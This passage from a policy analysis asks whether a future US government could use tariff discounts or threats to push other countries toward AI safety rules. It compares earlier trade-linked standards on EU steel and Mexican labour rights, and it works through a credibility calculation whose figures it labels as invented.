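The opposite prediction is that a safety-minded successor could use Trump's trade tactics to promote AI regulation abroad. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release and "U.S. led global cooperation" on common AI safety standards (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). House Democrats also circulated a letter urging Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). Neither proposal is about tariffs, but a future government could link them to AI rules.

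A US government that favours regulation could copy the forced-labour duties, which already set a lower rate for countries that adopt a regulation. It could offer the same discount to countries that require developers to test frontier models or report incidents. Its legal argument would be that countries without such rules give their developers an unfair advantage over American ones. That argument would be strained, and courts may decide in the present case how far USTR can go in treating another country's failure to regulate as an unfair practice.

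Past attempts to raise foreign standards through trade have had mixed results. In 2021 Biden replaced Trump's steel tariffs on the EU with quotas and proposed an arrangement that would favour steel made with lower emissions. The two sides gave themselves two years to agree but failed, partly because the US wouldn't promise to end the tariffs permanently, as the EU wanted. Trump ended the quotas in 2025.

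The United States had more success with labour rights in Mexico. In 2019 House Democrats refused to approve the new North American agreement until it included stronger enforcement of workers' rights. The resulting mechanism lets the United States act against individual Mexican factories that stop workers from organising, and Biden's administration used it more than 30 times. Trump's negotiators had agreed to it, both chambers approved the deal by large majorities, and American unions wanted it enforced. An AI standard that rests only on a president's tariff power would have none of these advantages.

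### Why should anyone believe the next offer?

Suppose that a country would have to spend $600 million on an AI regulator and a testing laboratory, in return for tariff relief worth $200 million a year. If the talks and the new law take until January 2031, it would get only $400 million before the next American presidential term begins. It should accept only if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that the next government will keep the deal for another four years, because a quarter of $800 million covers the missing $200 million. (The figures are invented.)

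A 25 percent chance is a modest requirement, even though the White House has changed parties in each of the last three presidential elections. But a country that adopted safety rules to satisfy one president might face retaliation for them from the next. It could protect itself by choosing rules that are inexpensive to adopt and easy to repeal, such as accepting American test results. If that cost $50 million, three months of tariff relief would cover it. Doubts about Washington's credibility therefore limit the size of its requests more than its ability to make them.

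Threats of new tariffs would be less believable than offers of discounts. A president who had campaigned against Trump's tariffs would struggle to justify new ones on Japan over the lack of fines in its AI law. In Europe a threat could also backfire. According to CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, European officials said privately that Washington's attacks were more likely to hinder than help their efforts to reduce regulation, because leaders don't want to seem to bow to outside pressure. Those leaders might resist American demands for stricter rules for the same reason. The EU's definition of economic coercion would cover such demands too, since it doesn't depend on the merits of the policy Washington wants.

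Tariff leverage would also target the wrong countries, because few of the governments most exposed to American tariffs have a frontier developer to regulate. China has several, but it can respond to tariffs by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. A law binding developers in the United States would cover most of the world's leading developers without any foreign government's consent. Other countries could also accept American tests and incident reports instead of building everything themselves, which would give Washington something to offer them. If Congress passed the law with votes from both parties, those countries would have better reason to expect it to last than any promise about tariffs.
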